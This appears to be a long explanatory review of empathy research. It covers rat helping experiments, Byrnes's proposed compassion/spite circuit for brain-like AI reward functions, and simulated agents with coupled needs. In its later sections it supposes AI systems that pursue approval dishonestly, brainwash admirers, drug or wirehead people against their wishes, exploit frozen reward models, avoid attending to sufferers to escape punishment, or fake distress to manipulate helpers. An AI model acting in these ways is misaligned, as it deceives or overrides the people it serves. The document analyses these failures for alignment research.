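If rats do free their companions because of the companions' distress, their persistence supports Byrnes's view. A rat that merely confused its cagemate's situation with its own should gradually learn that nothing bad happens to it when its cagemate is trapped. These rats had time to learn that an empty tube was not worth opening, but they kept freeing cagemates.

In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) later tested which companions rats help. The potential helpers were white Sprague-Dawley rats, and the trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawley or black-and-white Long-Evans rats.

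| Trapped rat | Helper's experience of that strain | Rats that learned to help |
|---|---|---|
| Own strain, cagemate | Grew up with it | 6 of 8 |
| Own strain, stranger | Grew up with it | 10 of 12 |
| Other strain, cagemate | Lived with this rat | 5 of 7 |
| Other strain, stranger | None | 4 of 16 |
| Other strain, stranger | Two weeks with a different member | 8 of 12 |
| Own strain, stranger | Almost none; grew up with the other strain | 1 of 8 |
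| Other strain, stranger | Grew up with it | 5 of 8 |

Spending two weeks with one Long-Evans rat made Sprague-Dawley rats willing to free other Long-Evans rats. Sprague-Dawley rats raised by Long-Evans mothers mostly ignored trapped rats of their own strain. The one exception was the only fostered rat that had been with another Sprague-Dawley pup after its eyes opened. These groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others, but the overall pattern is clear, with most rats helping familiar strains and few helping unfamiliar ones.

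This fits poorly with the prediction that empathy depends on similarity, because a fostered rat's body is much more like another Sprague-Dawley's than a Long-Evans rat's. Millidge could answer that empathy depends on similarity in the rat's model of the world, and that a rat with Long-Evans companions learns to group itself with them. But then familiarity would mostly determine which rats it empathizes with, and the kind of friend-or-enemy check Byrnes looks for would produce the same results.

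The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* describes work in which adolescent rats treated their own group and outsiders equally, while adult rats favoured their own. This difference would fit either a broad spillover that learning gradually narrows or an innate bias that appears as the brain matures.

Millidge argues that empathy is selective because evolution and learning can suppress the default. He cites brain recordings of Israeli and Palestinian teenagers who first responded to the suffering of both groups and, moments later, responded less to the other side's. This order fits his account well, but an account that allows both a default and its suppression is compatible with almost any pattern of helping, so observing which animals help cannot settle the argument. A better test would follow young animals to see whether concern fades when another's welfare has no effect on their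 own.

### What an AI would acquire

On a hopeful reading of Millidge's argument, an AI trained on human writing and given human tasks would represent human experiences in detail, perhaps in much the same way as it represents its own states. Its learned reward model might then give some weight to people's welfare. Developers could make the two sets of representations more similar, either by choosing suitable training data or by editing them directly, and then measure how the AI reacts to test cases.

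But Millidge also notes that the AI's situation would differ from a person's. It might run across a data centre with a direct internet connection, whereas a person has a single body and a small brain that nobody can copy. Such an AI may have no state that resembles having a burned hand. One commenter worries that, without shared drives, it would develop separate machinery for modelling people and for modelling itself.

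Spillover also extends only to what the AI already finds rewarding. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes agents that see only their own rewards and use a model of them to estimate what others receive. When the agents' reward functions differ, the estimate is what the agent itself would get in the other's place. An AI that valued only finished tasks might likewise be pleased to see a nurse complete a double shift, without noticing her exhaustion. The AI could also learn to want what others enjoy for itself, rather than wanting them to have it. Another commenter on Millidge's essay points out that someone who sees a friend enjoy chocolate may conclude that chocolate is worth having, which leads to competition when chocolate is scarce.

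Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small neural networks to choose moves for Frog in a game where Frog and Toad can progress only together. Some artificial neurons responded when either character ran out of energy. This overlap peaked early in training, then declined as the networks became more accurate. In one network that Wyrick examined closely, a pathway that made Frog leap to safety was fed almost entirely by these shared neurons, while the pathways that made Frog help also used neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress.

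The decline resembles the correction that Byrnes predicts, but the experiment did not test whether concern arises by default. Wyrick's program labelled the best move in each position, including when to help, and used the same number for either character's distress, which encouraged overlap from the start. The leap to safety is still informative, because a signal that does not distinguish whose distress it represents can easily lead to self-protection.

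Byrnes thinks designers should expect an AI to understand people very well and not care about them. Several research systems treat understanding and caring as separate parts. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) built a simulated robot that estimates a cat's welfare by imagining that the two have swapped places and applying its own learned values. The designers set how much this estimate counts. Robots with more selfish settings harmed the cat more often, which helped them survive because the cat was the only danger to them. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* also adds concern as a separate parameter. Yoshida and Man's agents could perceive a partner's hunger, but this alone did not reliably lead them to share food.

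Millidge accepts that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the spillover. He sees it as a starting signal that developers could strengthen through training, not as a complete solution. They could also freeze the reward model to keep the spillover from fading, but that would preserve the model's other mistakes too, and a capable AI might learn to exploit them. A frozen model also would not force the AI to pay attention to people. One commenter observes that a person who would be upset by the sight of a slaughterhouse can enjoy a burger by not thinking about the slaughterhouse.

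## A proposed brain circuit for compassion and spite

If Byrnes is right that understanding people does not lead to caring about them, something else in the brain has to produce the caring and protect it from later learning. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, revised 2026), he proposes a circuit that would do both. His proposal is the most detailed plan for copying human social instincts, because he wants a description that a programmer could turn into code.

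Byrnes is preparing for a possible future AI that learns much as the brain does, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). Its designers would have to write its reward function, and he hopes they can learn how from the human one. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which discusses his work, argues that AI researchers have largely mastered how to build networks and make them learn from errors, but have paid much less attention to which signals should train them. Byrnes's proposed circuit is still a hypothesis, and nobody has yet identified it in a brain.

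### Learned concepts and innate reactions

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by genes. These circuits supply the innate rewards and punishments that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

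The two parts have to work together, but it is hard to see how they could. A woman who hears that Xiu thinks she is cute may feel a thrill that she would not feel if the admirer were Fang. Her cortex represents each piece of news as an unlabeled pattern of activity that did not exist until she learned who these people were. Her genes therefore cannot have wired the pattern for "Xiu likes me" to delight. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

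The severity of the problem depends on whether the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, as he claims. He acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists think genes shape this part of the mind more directly. If they are right, some concepts about other people may be wired to feelings from the start, and the brain would need a simpler solution than the one he proposes.

### Four ingredients

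Byrnes builds his solution from four ingredients. The first is a set of innate detectors. For example, a skittering shape can set off alarm in the brainstem without any learned concept of a spider. Such detectors are crude, so this one might respond to a centipede and miss a motionless, odd-looking spider. Byrnes thinks nearly all animals also have detectors for members of their own species, since they treat their own kind differently when mating, fighting or raising young. In humans, these would respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. They trigger what he calls the social attention reflex, a brief, involuntary change in attention.

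Detectors cannot explain why people get nervous when told there is a spider behind them, so Byrnes adds short-term predictors, which learn what concepts tend to be active when an innate reaction occurs. A predictor compares its output with the actual reaction and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Eventually the word "spider" is enough to set off the reaction. Thinking about an absent friend can trigger the social attention reflex in the same way.

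A reader objected that someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike does not become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the person does learn a faint association, probably too weak to notice, and that encountering a few harmless bikes will erase it.

The third ingredient controls when a predictor learns. One type of predictor, which Byrnes calls an interoceptive concept finder, links a person's concepts of feelings to the state of their body. For example, when a man notices his heart pounding, the predictor learns to associate his concept of agitation with actual agitation in his body. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple program that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents something.

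This predictor should learn only while the man is paying attention to his own body. If he is reading about a hero in a rage, his concept of rage is active, but he may be only mildly angry or not angry at all. Learning from this mismatch would weaken a correct link. Byrnes therefore suggests that the brain sets the predictor's learning rate to zero at such times, while the predictor keeps producing output.

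The fourth ingredient uses that output to read another person's feelings. Suppose Zoe comes into the room looking tense:

1. Her face triggers the onlooker's social attention reflex, which directs attention to her and briefly away from the onlooker's own body.
2. The onlooker's concepts of feelings no longer have to match what the body is reporting. They settle on whatever fits the onlooker's other thoughts, which are about Zoe, so the concept of stress becomes active.
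3. The predictor that learned from the onlooker's own stress responds to this concept.
4. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the signal to the Steering Subsystem, where it counts as information about someone else.

The onlooker must already associate Zoe's appearance with stress. Byrnes thinks people learn many of these associations from their own experience. A child who feels pleased and notices that she is smiling connects the two, so another person's smile later activates her concept of pleasure.

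An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* distinguishes this reading from the onlooker's own reaction. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, one predictor learns that her arrival is stressful for the onlooker. Another, trained on the onlooker's inner feelings, responds if Zoe herself seems stressed. The brain can therefore register both that Zoe is relaxed and that her arrival is bad for the onlooker.

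Byrnes calls the reading a transient empathetic simulation, but he concedes that this term may overstate what is only a learned association lasting a fraction of a second. The reading is a minimal form of affective mirroring, since the onlooker does not have to share Zoe's stress in any lasting way or see the situation from her point of view.

Switching off learning also solves the problem that Byrnes raised against Millidge. In the tofu example, the learner stopped valuing Ahmed's meals because each one corrected its prediction. If a predictor stops learning whenever attention is on Ahmed, his meals won't change its output.

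### From a reading to a reward

A reading of Zoe's stress does not yet give the onlooker any reason to help her. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit converts such readings into rewards and punishments. He presents it in words and diagrams. The following formula is a simplification for illustration, not his own:

$$R = p \times a \times f \times e$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the onlooker's brain has detected a person and the reflex is active, and 0 otherwise. The onlooker's momentary arousal, $a$, is 0 or more and reflects how much seems to be at stake. The friend-or-enemy setting, $f$, runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to 1 for a close friend. The other person's apparent pleasure, $e$, is negative if they seem to be suffering.

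| Situation | $p$ | $a$ | $f$ | $e$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is suffering | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| An enemy is suffering | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| A friend is suffering, but the onlooker's attention is elsewhere | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

A friend's suffering is unpleasant for the onlooker, who can end that feeling by helping. An enemy's suffering is rewarding, which gives the onlooker a reason to prolong it. Byrnes calls this the compassion/spite circuit because the same mechanism produces both motives.

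But the onlooker can also end the punishment by ignoring the friend. If help only brings the friend's apparent pleasure up to 0, helping and ignoring get the same score. Batson's students faced a similar choice, and many of the distressed ones left. Helping has the advantage only if it raises that pleasure above 0, or if something keeps the onlooker's attention on the friend.

Looking away works less well than the formula suggests, because thoughts can also trigger the reward. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) explains this with another spider example. If the reward function could detect only visible spiders, people would learn that closing their eyes makes the danger go away. But predictors also feed into the reward function, so believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant even with closed eyes. Likewise, believing that a friend abroad is suffering can be painful, and that pain is a real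 punishment that later learning will not remove.

Arousal is separate from friendship. Byrnes might feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss, but more is at stake with the boss, so he would react more strongly to the boss's feelings. Because arousal multiplies everything else, a person with very little of it would feel little compassion or spite. Byrnes suspects that low arousal causes one kind of sociopathy.

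He says much less about what determines the friend-or-enemy setting. One possibility is that people who bring good things, such as food when one is hungry, gradually come to count as friends. He expects many other innate circuits to affect the setting too, and leaves them for later work. This is a serious gap for AI safety because the setting controls whether the AI would want a person to be happy or miserable.

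A reader of *Social drives 1* questioned whether the sign flips for enemies, citing a survey in Afghanistan. In it, 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not. These answers do not show what people would feel, since someone might spare a hated enemy out of principle. But if vivid suffering can arouse sympathy even for an enemy, a single setting is too simple.

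### Sympathy and approval

*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four groups, based on whether the other person counts as a friend and whether that person is thinking about the onlooker.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: the onlooker wants them to be happy | Approval Reward: the onlooker wants them to think well of the onlooker |
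| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: the onlooker wants them to suffer | Provocation Reward: the onlooker wants to pick a fight |

Approval Reward needs no additional circuit. The social attention reflex responds strongly when somebody makes eye contact or says "hey". At those moments, they are usually thinking about the person they are addressing, and if they seem pleased, it is often with that person. Over thousands of such moments, people learn to want others to feel good about them in particular. Byrnes attributes much to this reward, including pride, the pursuit of status and the wish to follow social norms. He also thinks it explains why people often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before they noticed it.

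Byrnes proposes that the same circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, but that the balance between them depends on what triggers the circuit. He imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts strongly to eye contact. She would grow up with a strong desire for approval and less compassion. He suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, because they notice people readily but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. These explanations are speculative, and Byrnes has not checked his further prediction that thrill-seekers and other people with low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion.

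### How sympathy misfires

Byrnes lists five ways in which someone can fail to feel sympathy for a person who is suffering. Each corresponds to a term in the formula:

- The onlooker is thinking about something else, so $p$ is 0.
- The onlooker is looking at the person without really seeing a person, perhaps because they focus on a deformity instead of the face, or think of the person as an automaton. Here too, $p$ is 0.
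- The onlooker sees the person as an enemy, so $f$ is negative.
- The person seems unimportant, so $a$ is close to 0.
- The onlooker wrongly believes that the person is fine, so $e$ is too high.

Onlookers sometimes bring about these five failures themselves, because sympathy for a suffering person is unpleasant. A slave owner might avoid the fields, regard the slaves as less than human or decide that they are content. People who work with trauma victims sometimes burn out and quit.

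Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. His explanations include love, a general interest in other people, and anxiety, which can force attention onto a problem. Approval Reward also helps, since people enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion.

Beliefs are also somewhat hard to change at will. A reader suggested that if the circuit worked as described, people would make themselves happy all day by pretending that others were happy. Byrnes answered that the brain learns its model of the world by predicting what will happen, so someone who knows that Sally is miserable cannot simply decide to believe otherwise, although they may talk themselves into it indirectly. Byrnes declined to give part of his reasoning because he does not want to discuss some details of brain algorithms in public.

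An AI trained with this reward would have similar incentives. If it could choose which hospital wards to monitor, it could avoid punishment by choosing the quiet ones. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests making attention to people rewarding in itself for the AI. That would help with the first failure on the list, but an attentive AI could still misjudge how someone feels or treat them as unimportant.

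Sympathy can also extend too far. Byrnes gives a deliberately silly example of someone who spends money on the welfare of teddy bears, and a real one, Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. That Lemoine was mistaken is Byrnes's opinion, and it depends on whether LaMDA had any welfare to protect.

People can also manipulate a sympathetic agent by faking emotions, because the circuit responds to how they seem to feel. A patient who wanted more painkillers than was safe could groan until a care robot gave in. Even real distress can mislead the agent into helping one person at another's expense, or relieving pain now in a way that makes things worse later.

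Sympathy can even lead people to override what others want for themselves. Someone driven by sympathy alone would be inclined to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against that person's wishes, if the drug worked well enough. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from acting on such impulses.

### What a copy would need

The predictors in Byrnes's account must learn from the agent's own feelings before they can detect anyone else's. An AI that closely copied this circuit would therefore need internal states, concepts that represent them and a signal that carries information about them to the reward function. None of these obviously requires a biological body. For instance, a homeostatic agent's energy level could serve as a simple training signal for a predictor, whether or not the agent felt anything.

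The harder part is connecting the agent's states to the signs people show. A child can learn what a smile means partly because she smiles when she is pleased. A robot that slows down when its battery is low might misread an old man's slow walk as a sign of low battery. It would have to learn from observation or language that he is tired or his knees hurt.

Empathy may not require an exact match between feelings. The compassion/spite circuit uses general pleasure and displeasure, so a person born unable to feel pain could recognise a burn victim's distress through other unpleasant experiences. This would fit Danziger's finding that such patients judge pain well when they can see it in someone's face. An AI with only one internal state, however, would have very little basis for recognising others' feelings.

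*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also describes a way to avoid this training. The AI could watch many videos of people and form concepts of human emotions to predict what people will do. Programmers would then find and label those concepts inside the AI so that the reward function could use them. The AI would not need emotions of its own. Byrnes currently leans towards this approach, although he has not worked out whether other parts of his plan would require the AI to have human-like feelings.

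If the programmers keep training the AI on new labels, it may eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. But if they stop, the AI's concepts may change as it learns, until the old labels mean something else. Byrnes has no solution to this problem that he finds satisfactory.

Other parts would be easier to engineer. Programs can already detect human faces and speech, and Byrnes would tune them to people rather than animals, reasoning that people would mostly want the AI to treat animals well anyway. Designers could also choose whose approval the AI wants.

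The most obvious change is to remove spite by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting to always be positive. Byrnes thinks sympathy for victims would give such an AI enough reason to stop bullies. He is concerned, however, that an AI that has never felt a major human emotion may be unable to read it in others. It might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training. Labelling the AI's concepts directly might remove that need.

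### The evidence so far

Byrnes regards the two subsystems, the innate detectors, and the predictors as "rock-solid", and he feels fairly good about the roles of attention and the brief reading of others' feelings. He describes the compassion/spite circuit itself as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Some components of the circuit resemble mechanisms that neuroscientists have found. The superior colliculus in the brainstem processes simple visual patterns, and the amygdala learns to predict innate reactions. The locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons that Byrnes thinks controls arousal, can change its activity within half a second, which is fast enough for the proposed circuit. He expects the friend-or-enemy setting to consist of two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do.

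Mouse experiments on parenting offer mixed support for that last idea. When Wu and colleagues stimulated the cells for caring, males stopped attacking pups, but when Autry and colleagues silenced the cells for attack, males did not become caring. If the two sets of cells simply inhibited each other, silencing the attack cells should have made the caring cells more active. Both experiments studied reactions to pups, so the circuit Byrnes proposes may involve different cells.

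Rat experiments are weaker evidence for the circuit than they might seem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites a 2015 experiment by Márquez and colleagues, in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and Ben-Ami Bartal's finding that rats free trapped companions from familiar strains. Byrnes admits that neither result requires his circuit. For example, rats may make a certain squeak when happy, and other rats may simply find it rewarding. He has found no evidence either way about whether rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they hate.

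The recordings by Carrillo and colleagues are closer to what he needs, because his predictor has to learn from the animal's own feelings and then respond to another's. The cells that responded both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's could serve as this predictor, but they seem to be a minority even in a region that responds strongly to others' pain. Krishnan's brain scans, in which the overall pattern for felt pain did not carry over to observed pain, also suggest that any shared signal is small or localised.

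Nobody knows where most of the circuit is. Byrnes's best guess for the social attention reflex is the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, which contains the galanin cells involved in parenting. For the interoceptive concept finder, he lists several regions but says he does not know. He proposes finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its connections and testing the cells they lead to one by one. A complete map of a mouse's neural connections would help, and he thinks one could be ready within years.

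The theory has changed several times. *Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?* (2024) explored an earlier idea that Byrnes now calls wrong. In May 2026, he rewrote much of the current account to remove errors and what he called muddled thinking, and published *Neuroscience of human social instincts* as a preprint.

The revision introduced the interoceptive concept finder and gave a clearer reason for switching off its learning. It kept the four ingredients and the formula's main terms. The recorded changes make the hypothesis easier to test, but they came from rethinking and readers' criticism, so they don't add evidence for it.

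### Whether the AI would be safe

Byrnes does not claim that an AI with these rewards would be safe. Sympathy Reward alone might produce a machine that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible, whatever they think about it. He imagines it strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips, or replacing humanity with something that can feel more pleasure.

Byrnes wants Approval Reward to counteract this by making the AI care about people's preferences, social norms and its own good character. But an AI that wants approval could get it dishonestly. He thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react to the impression they get. A very powerful AI might brainwash people into admiring it.

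Byrnes considers whether good character would survive a great imbalance of power. The pessimistic argument is that the desire for approval keeps people honest mainly because they might get caught, and a far more capable AI could be sure that it would not. The optimistic argument is that people also try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character, whom nobody can brainwash, would think of them. He concludes that motives strong enough to survive such an imbalance are possible, but would not arise automatically.

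The strengths of the two rewards also matter. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward overwhelms everything else, and an extremely weak one has no effect. Byrnes expects a workable range in between but does not know where it is.

For now, he favours building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that works out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and discusses the options with people. He would give it an innate dislike of confusion, hoping it will come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them honestly. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but the alternatives he has considered seem worse to him.

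## Simulated agents whose needs are linked

Nobody has built the circuit Byrnes describes, but researchers have programmed a much simpler link between one agent's state and another's, which Yoshida and Man call homeostatic coupling. Each agent has a drive, a number that measures how far it is from its set point. Coupling makes a partner's drive part of the agent's own. Yoshida and Man published their first experiments in December 2024. In a second set, published in June 2025, the agents had to infer each other's state.

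### One piece of food

The total drive of a coupled agent is

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}},$$

where $w$ sets how much the partner's need counts. Yoshida and Man used $w = 0.5$. The agent earns reward whenever this total falls, just as an uncoupled agent does when its own drive falls.

Suppose the agent's energy is −0.1 and its partner's is −0.4. Both have a set point of 0, and each one's drive is the squared distance of its energy from that point. The agent holds one piece of food, which adds 0.1 to the energy of whoever eats it.

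| | Agent's drive | Partner's drive | Total drive | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 | – |
| The agent eats | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| The agent passes the food | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.035 |

Passing the food reduces the total more, so the agent passes it. For this single step, it does so whenever $0.07w > 0.01$, that is, when $w > 1/7$.

The coupled agent still favors its own needs to some extent. If both agents were at −0.4, eating would cut the total by 0.07 and passing by only 0.035. With $w$ at 0.5, the partner has to be roughly twice as far below its set point before passing cuts the total more than eating does.

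### Three small worlds

The simplest experiment imitates a study of brown capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, an agent at High has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it eats. The simulation ends if either agent spends ten steps in a row at Low.

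A Possessor that regulates only its own energy should always eat, because passing the food always risks dropping its level to Low. Yoshida and Man compared this agent with three others.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts as its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, the Possessor did not learn to share and the simulations stayed short. In the "affective" and "full" conditions, it learned to share and both agents survived for long periods. The affective Possessor could not see when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food very often as a precaution. The full Possessor passed food mainly when the Partner was at Low.

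The second world is a row of five positions, with the Partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The Possessor has to pick up food, carry it to the Partner and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number that falls by 0.003 per step, and the simulation ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. Again, only coupled agents learned to help.

Helping requires little sacrifice in this world. A piece of food lasts an agent about 33 steps, and a delivery and the walk back take about ten, so the Possessor has plenty of time to feed both agents. The experiment shows that a standard learning algorithm can discover a helpful sequence of several actions, but it gives little evidence of what the agent would do if helping required a large sacrifice.

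The simulation also provides some accidental evidence about shutdown, because it ended for both agents when the Partner starved. The uncoupled Possessors let this happen even when they could see the Partner's energy. This fits the argument that a homeostatic agent near its set point loses almost nothing when its rewards stop. But the Possessors may instead have failed to learn that the Partner's starvation would end the simulation.

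In the third simulated world, both agents move around a two-dimensional field. An agent whose energy is below −0.7 cannot move, and at each step each agent also has a 0.05% chance of an accident that drops it to that level. A stranded agent depends on its partner to bring food. Yoshida and Man show one example of a coupled agent collecting food and returning to feed its stranded partner. Uncoupled agents did not learn to do this, even though they could be stranded too.

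That last result is little evidence against Christov-Moore's argument that vulnerable agents will look after others to keep their own options open, because the argument concerns agents that plan far ahead. An agent in this world has an accident about once every 2,000 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its value, so these agents had almost no reason to keep a future rescuer alive.

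### Reading a partner through oneself

In the 2024 experiments, the program supplied the partner's true energy level. Animals have to infer such things from faces, voices and behaviour. In 2025, Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a small fixed network computes from its energy. The agent learns to read these expressions by first studying its own:

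1. It records its own energy together with the expression it is showing at the time.
2. A second network, the self-decoder, learns to work backwards from the expression to the energy. The agent's real energy supplies the correct answer.
3. The agent runs its partner's expression through the same decoder, which gives an estimate of the partner's energy.
4. The program turns this estimate into a drive and adds half of it to the agent's own.

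The decoder never learns from the partner's true energy. Byrnes's interoceptive concept finder likewise learns only from a person's own feelings and then responds to someone else's. But Yoshida and Man wrote the rule that connects the decoder to the reward, whereas Byrnes has to explain how a brain could make that connection.

The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, averaged over 20 runs. Where there are two figures, one is for when the agent observed its partner's raw expression and the other is for when it observed the decoder's estimate.

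| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 or 342 | 368 or 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 or 2,812 | 1,125 or 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps. The cognitive agents' partners lasted about that long, so they probably got little or no food. With a trained decoder, coupling kept both agents alive at least six times as long. The full condition's advantage over the affective one is less certain, because the affective result varied by more than 500 steps in either direction.

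Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to help, and they could not fully explain why it did. A random network may, by chance, produce a number that moves further from zero as the partner gets hungrier, which would be enough to make feeding the partner rewarding. In other runs, the number may move the wrong way, which would fit the very wide spread of results with untrained decoders.

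The method depends on both agents expressing the same state in the same way. Yoshida and Man ensured this by giving them identical expression networks, assuming that members of a species show their feelings alike. But robots and people show their states differently, so a robot would not recognize a person's pain using a decoder trained on its own signals. Designers would need something like the labelled human emotions that Byrnes considers, and the robot would then no longer understand people through its own states.

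Even a perfect reading of someone's body would leave out what the person wants. If a robot's drive included the blood sugar of a man with diabetes, the robot might hide his birthday cake even if he had decided to have a slice, because the formula for its drive has no term for his decision.

### Whether the agents care or follow the score

Coupling adds the partner's welfare to the agent's reward. An agent that maximises this reward will try to keep both its own drive and its partner's small, so helping largely follows from the design. Observation alone unsurprisingly changed little, because the agent was not rewarded for using what it saw.

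The word "affective" may also overstate what the program does. In the first two worlds, even the Possessor's own hunger does not weaken or slow it. In the third, an agent that runs low on energy can no longer move, but its partner's hunger directly affects only its reward. If a programmer deleted the coupling term, the Partner's hunger would no longer affect the Possessor's behaviour in the first two worlds, except by ending the simulation, so by the deletion test for needs and scores it is closer to a score.

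Sanyal (2026) argues in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* that coupling differs from a bonus for helping. Sanyal's small, hand-written controller does not learn, and it chooses actions by predicting its own internal state. The partner's distress enters that state before the controller plans. The simulation continues if the partner dies, which removes one possible hidden reason to help.

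In a one-step test, the possessor started with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The possessor ate the food at low coupling strengths and passed it once the strength exceeded about 0.91. Passing the food left the possessor at 0.54 and the partner at 0.44, while eating it left them at 0.79 and 0.19. Sanyal then altered the controller. Cutting the coupling or feeding the wrong partner's energy into it stopped the helping, while a sham change had no effect.

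These tests show clearly which part of the program produces the helping. They are less convincing as evidence that coupling differs from a bonus. Sanyal's planner is designed to limit several quantities, including coupled distress, which is the agent's own distress plus a multiple of its partner's. A planner that directly subtracted points for the partner's distress would do much the same.

Sanyal's results also show that a coupling strength $w$ that makes the agent help in one setting may not do so in another. In a longer task, where the agent had to carry food along a corridor, a strength of 0.25 was enough to make it help. When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy, no strength up to 1 led to a rescue in the time available.

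### Partners that exploit concern

A coupled agent responds to apparent need, which gives other agents a reason to fake need. Yoshida and Man's agents could not do this because a fixed network determined their expressions. But an agent that can choose its signals could learn to exaggerate its hunger, and similar agents may eventually be able to choose theirs. Yoshida writes on his personal website, *Verum factum*, that he now studies how communication emerges in artificial agents from the desire to survive.

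*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that turns from green to red when it is in distress and learns to associate the colour with the state. When it later sees another agent turn red, the simulated neurons that were active during its own distress become active again and lower its level of simulated dopamine. Helping the other agent turn green again raises that level, which acts as a reward. The researchers gave this reward extra weight so that the agent would put helping ahead of its own task. They also tested what happens when a partner fakes distress.

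They then introduced a partner that turned red half the time when it was safe. As a defence, they had the agent check whether the partner's surroundings resembled places where the agent itself had been in distress. The table gives totals for ten trials, each lasting until the agent completed its own task or reached 100 steps.

| Partner | Genuine rescues | Rescues of a faker | Own task completed |
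|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Faking, no defence | 124 | 63 | 4 |
| Faking, with defence | 12 | 0 | 10 |

Without the defence, a third of the agent's rescues were wasted, and it usually failed to finish its own task. The defence worked completely, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this deception was easy to detect. The defence would not help against a partner that fakes distress in a dangerous place, and it could make the agent ignore real distress when the agent cannot see the cause.

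A partner can also exploit an agent's concern without lying. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* examines this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent in this study gives a share $\lambda$ of its concern to the other player's points and the rest to its own.

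Pairs of agents with $\lambda$ at 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Pairs of purely selfish agents never did, even when they had learned to predict each other. But when an agent with $\lambda$ at 0.6 met a selfish one, it kept cooperating and got almost nothing, while the selfish agent collected about 5 points per round. In another test, against a player that always defected, the agent with $\lambda$ at 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway.

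This follows from the payoffs. If the agent expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth $5\lambda$ to it and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates when $\lambda$ is above 0.2. If it expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth $5(1-\lambda)$, so it cooperates only when $\lambda$ is above 0.4. The agent therefore needs less concern for its partner to give in to an exploiter than to cooperate with a fair partner, because it counts the exploiter's large gain as a good result.

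This version of the agent could not reduce its concern for partners who do not return it, and the researchers suggest adding that ability. It would make sense between competing machines but would be worrying in a care robot, since many patients can give nothing back and some are rude. A robot that withdrew its concern from them would have something like Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting, with the same risks.

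In the same study, some agents were given a negative weight, so that they valued each other's losses. Both players then defected in every round, but purely selfish agents defected almost as often, in 99.9% of rounds. A safety test based on this game could not distinguish an AI that was indifferent to people from one that wished them harm.

### Avoiding the partner or changing the coupling

Yoshida and Man's coupled agents could not escape their partner's need, because the program calculated it at every step wherever the agents were. A robot with a camera could escape it by looking away if its program counted only the partners it could currently see. In the worked example, looking away would reduce the total drive by 0.08, the partner's whole contribution, while passing the food would reduce it by only 0.035. Looking back would undo the reduction, so the robot would learn to keep looking away.

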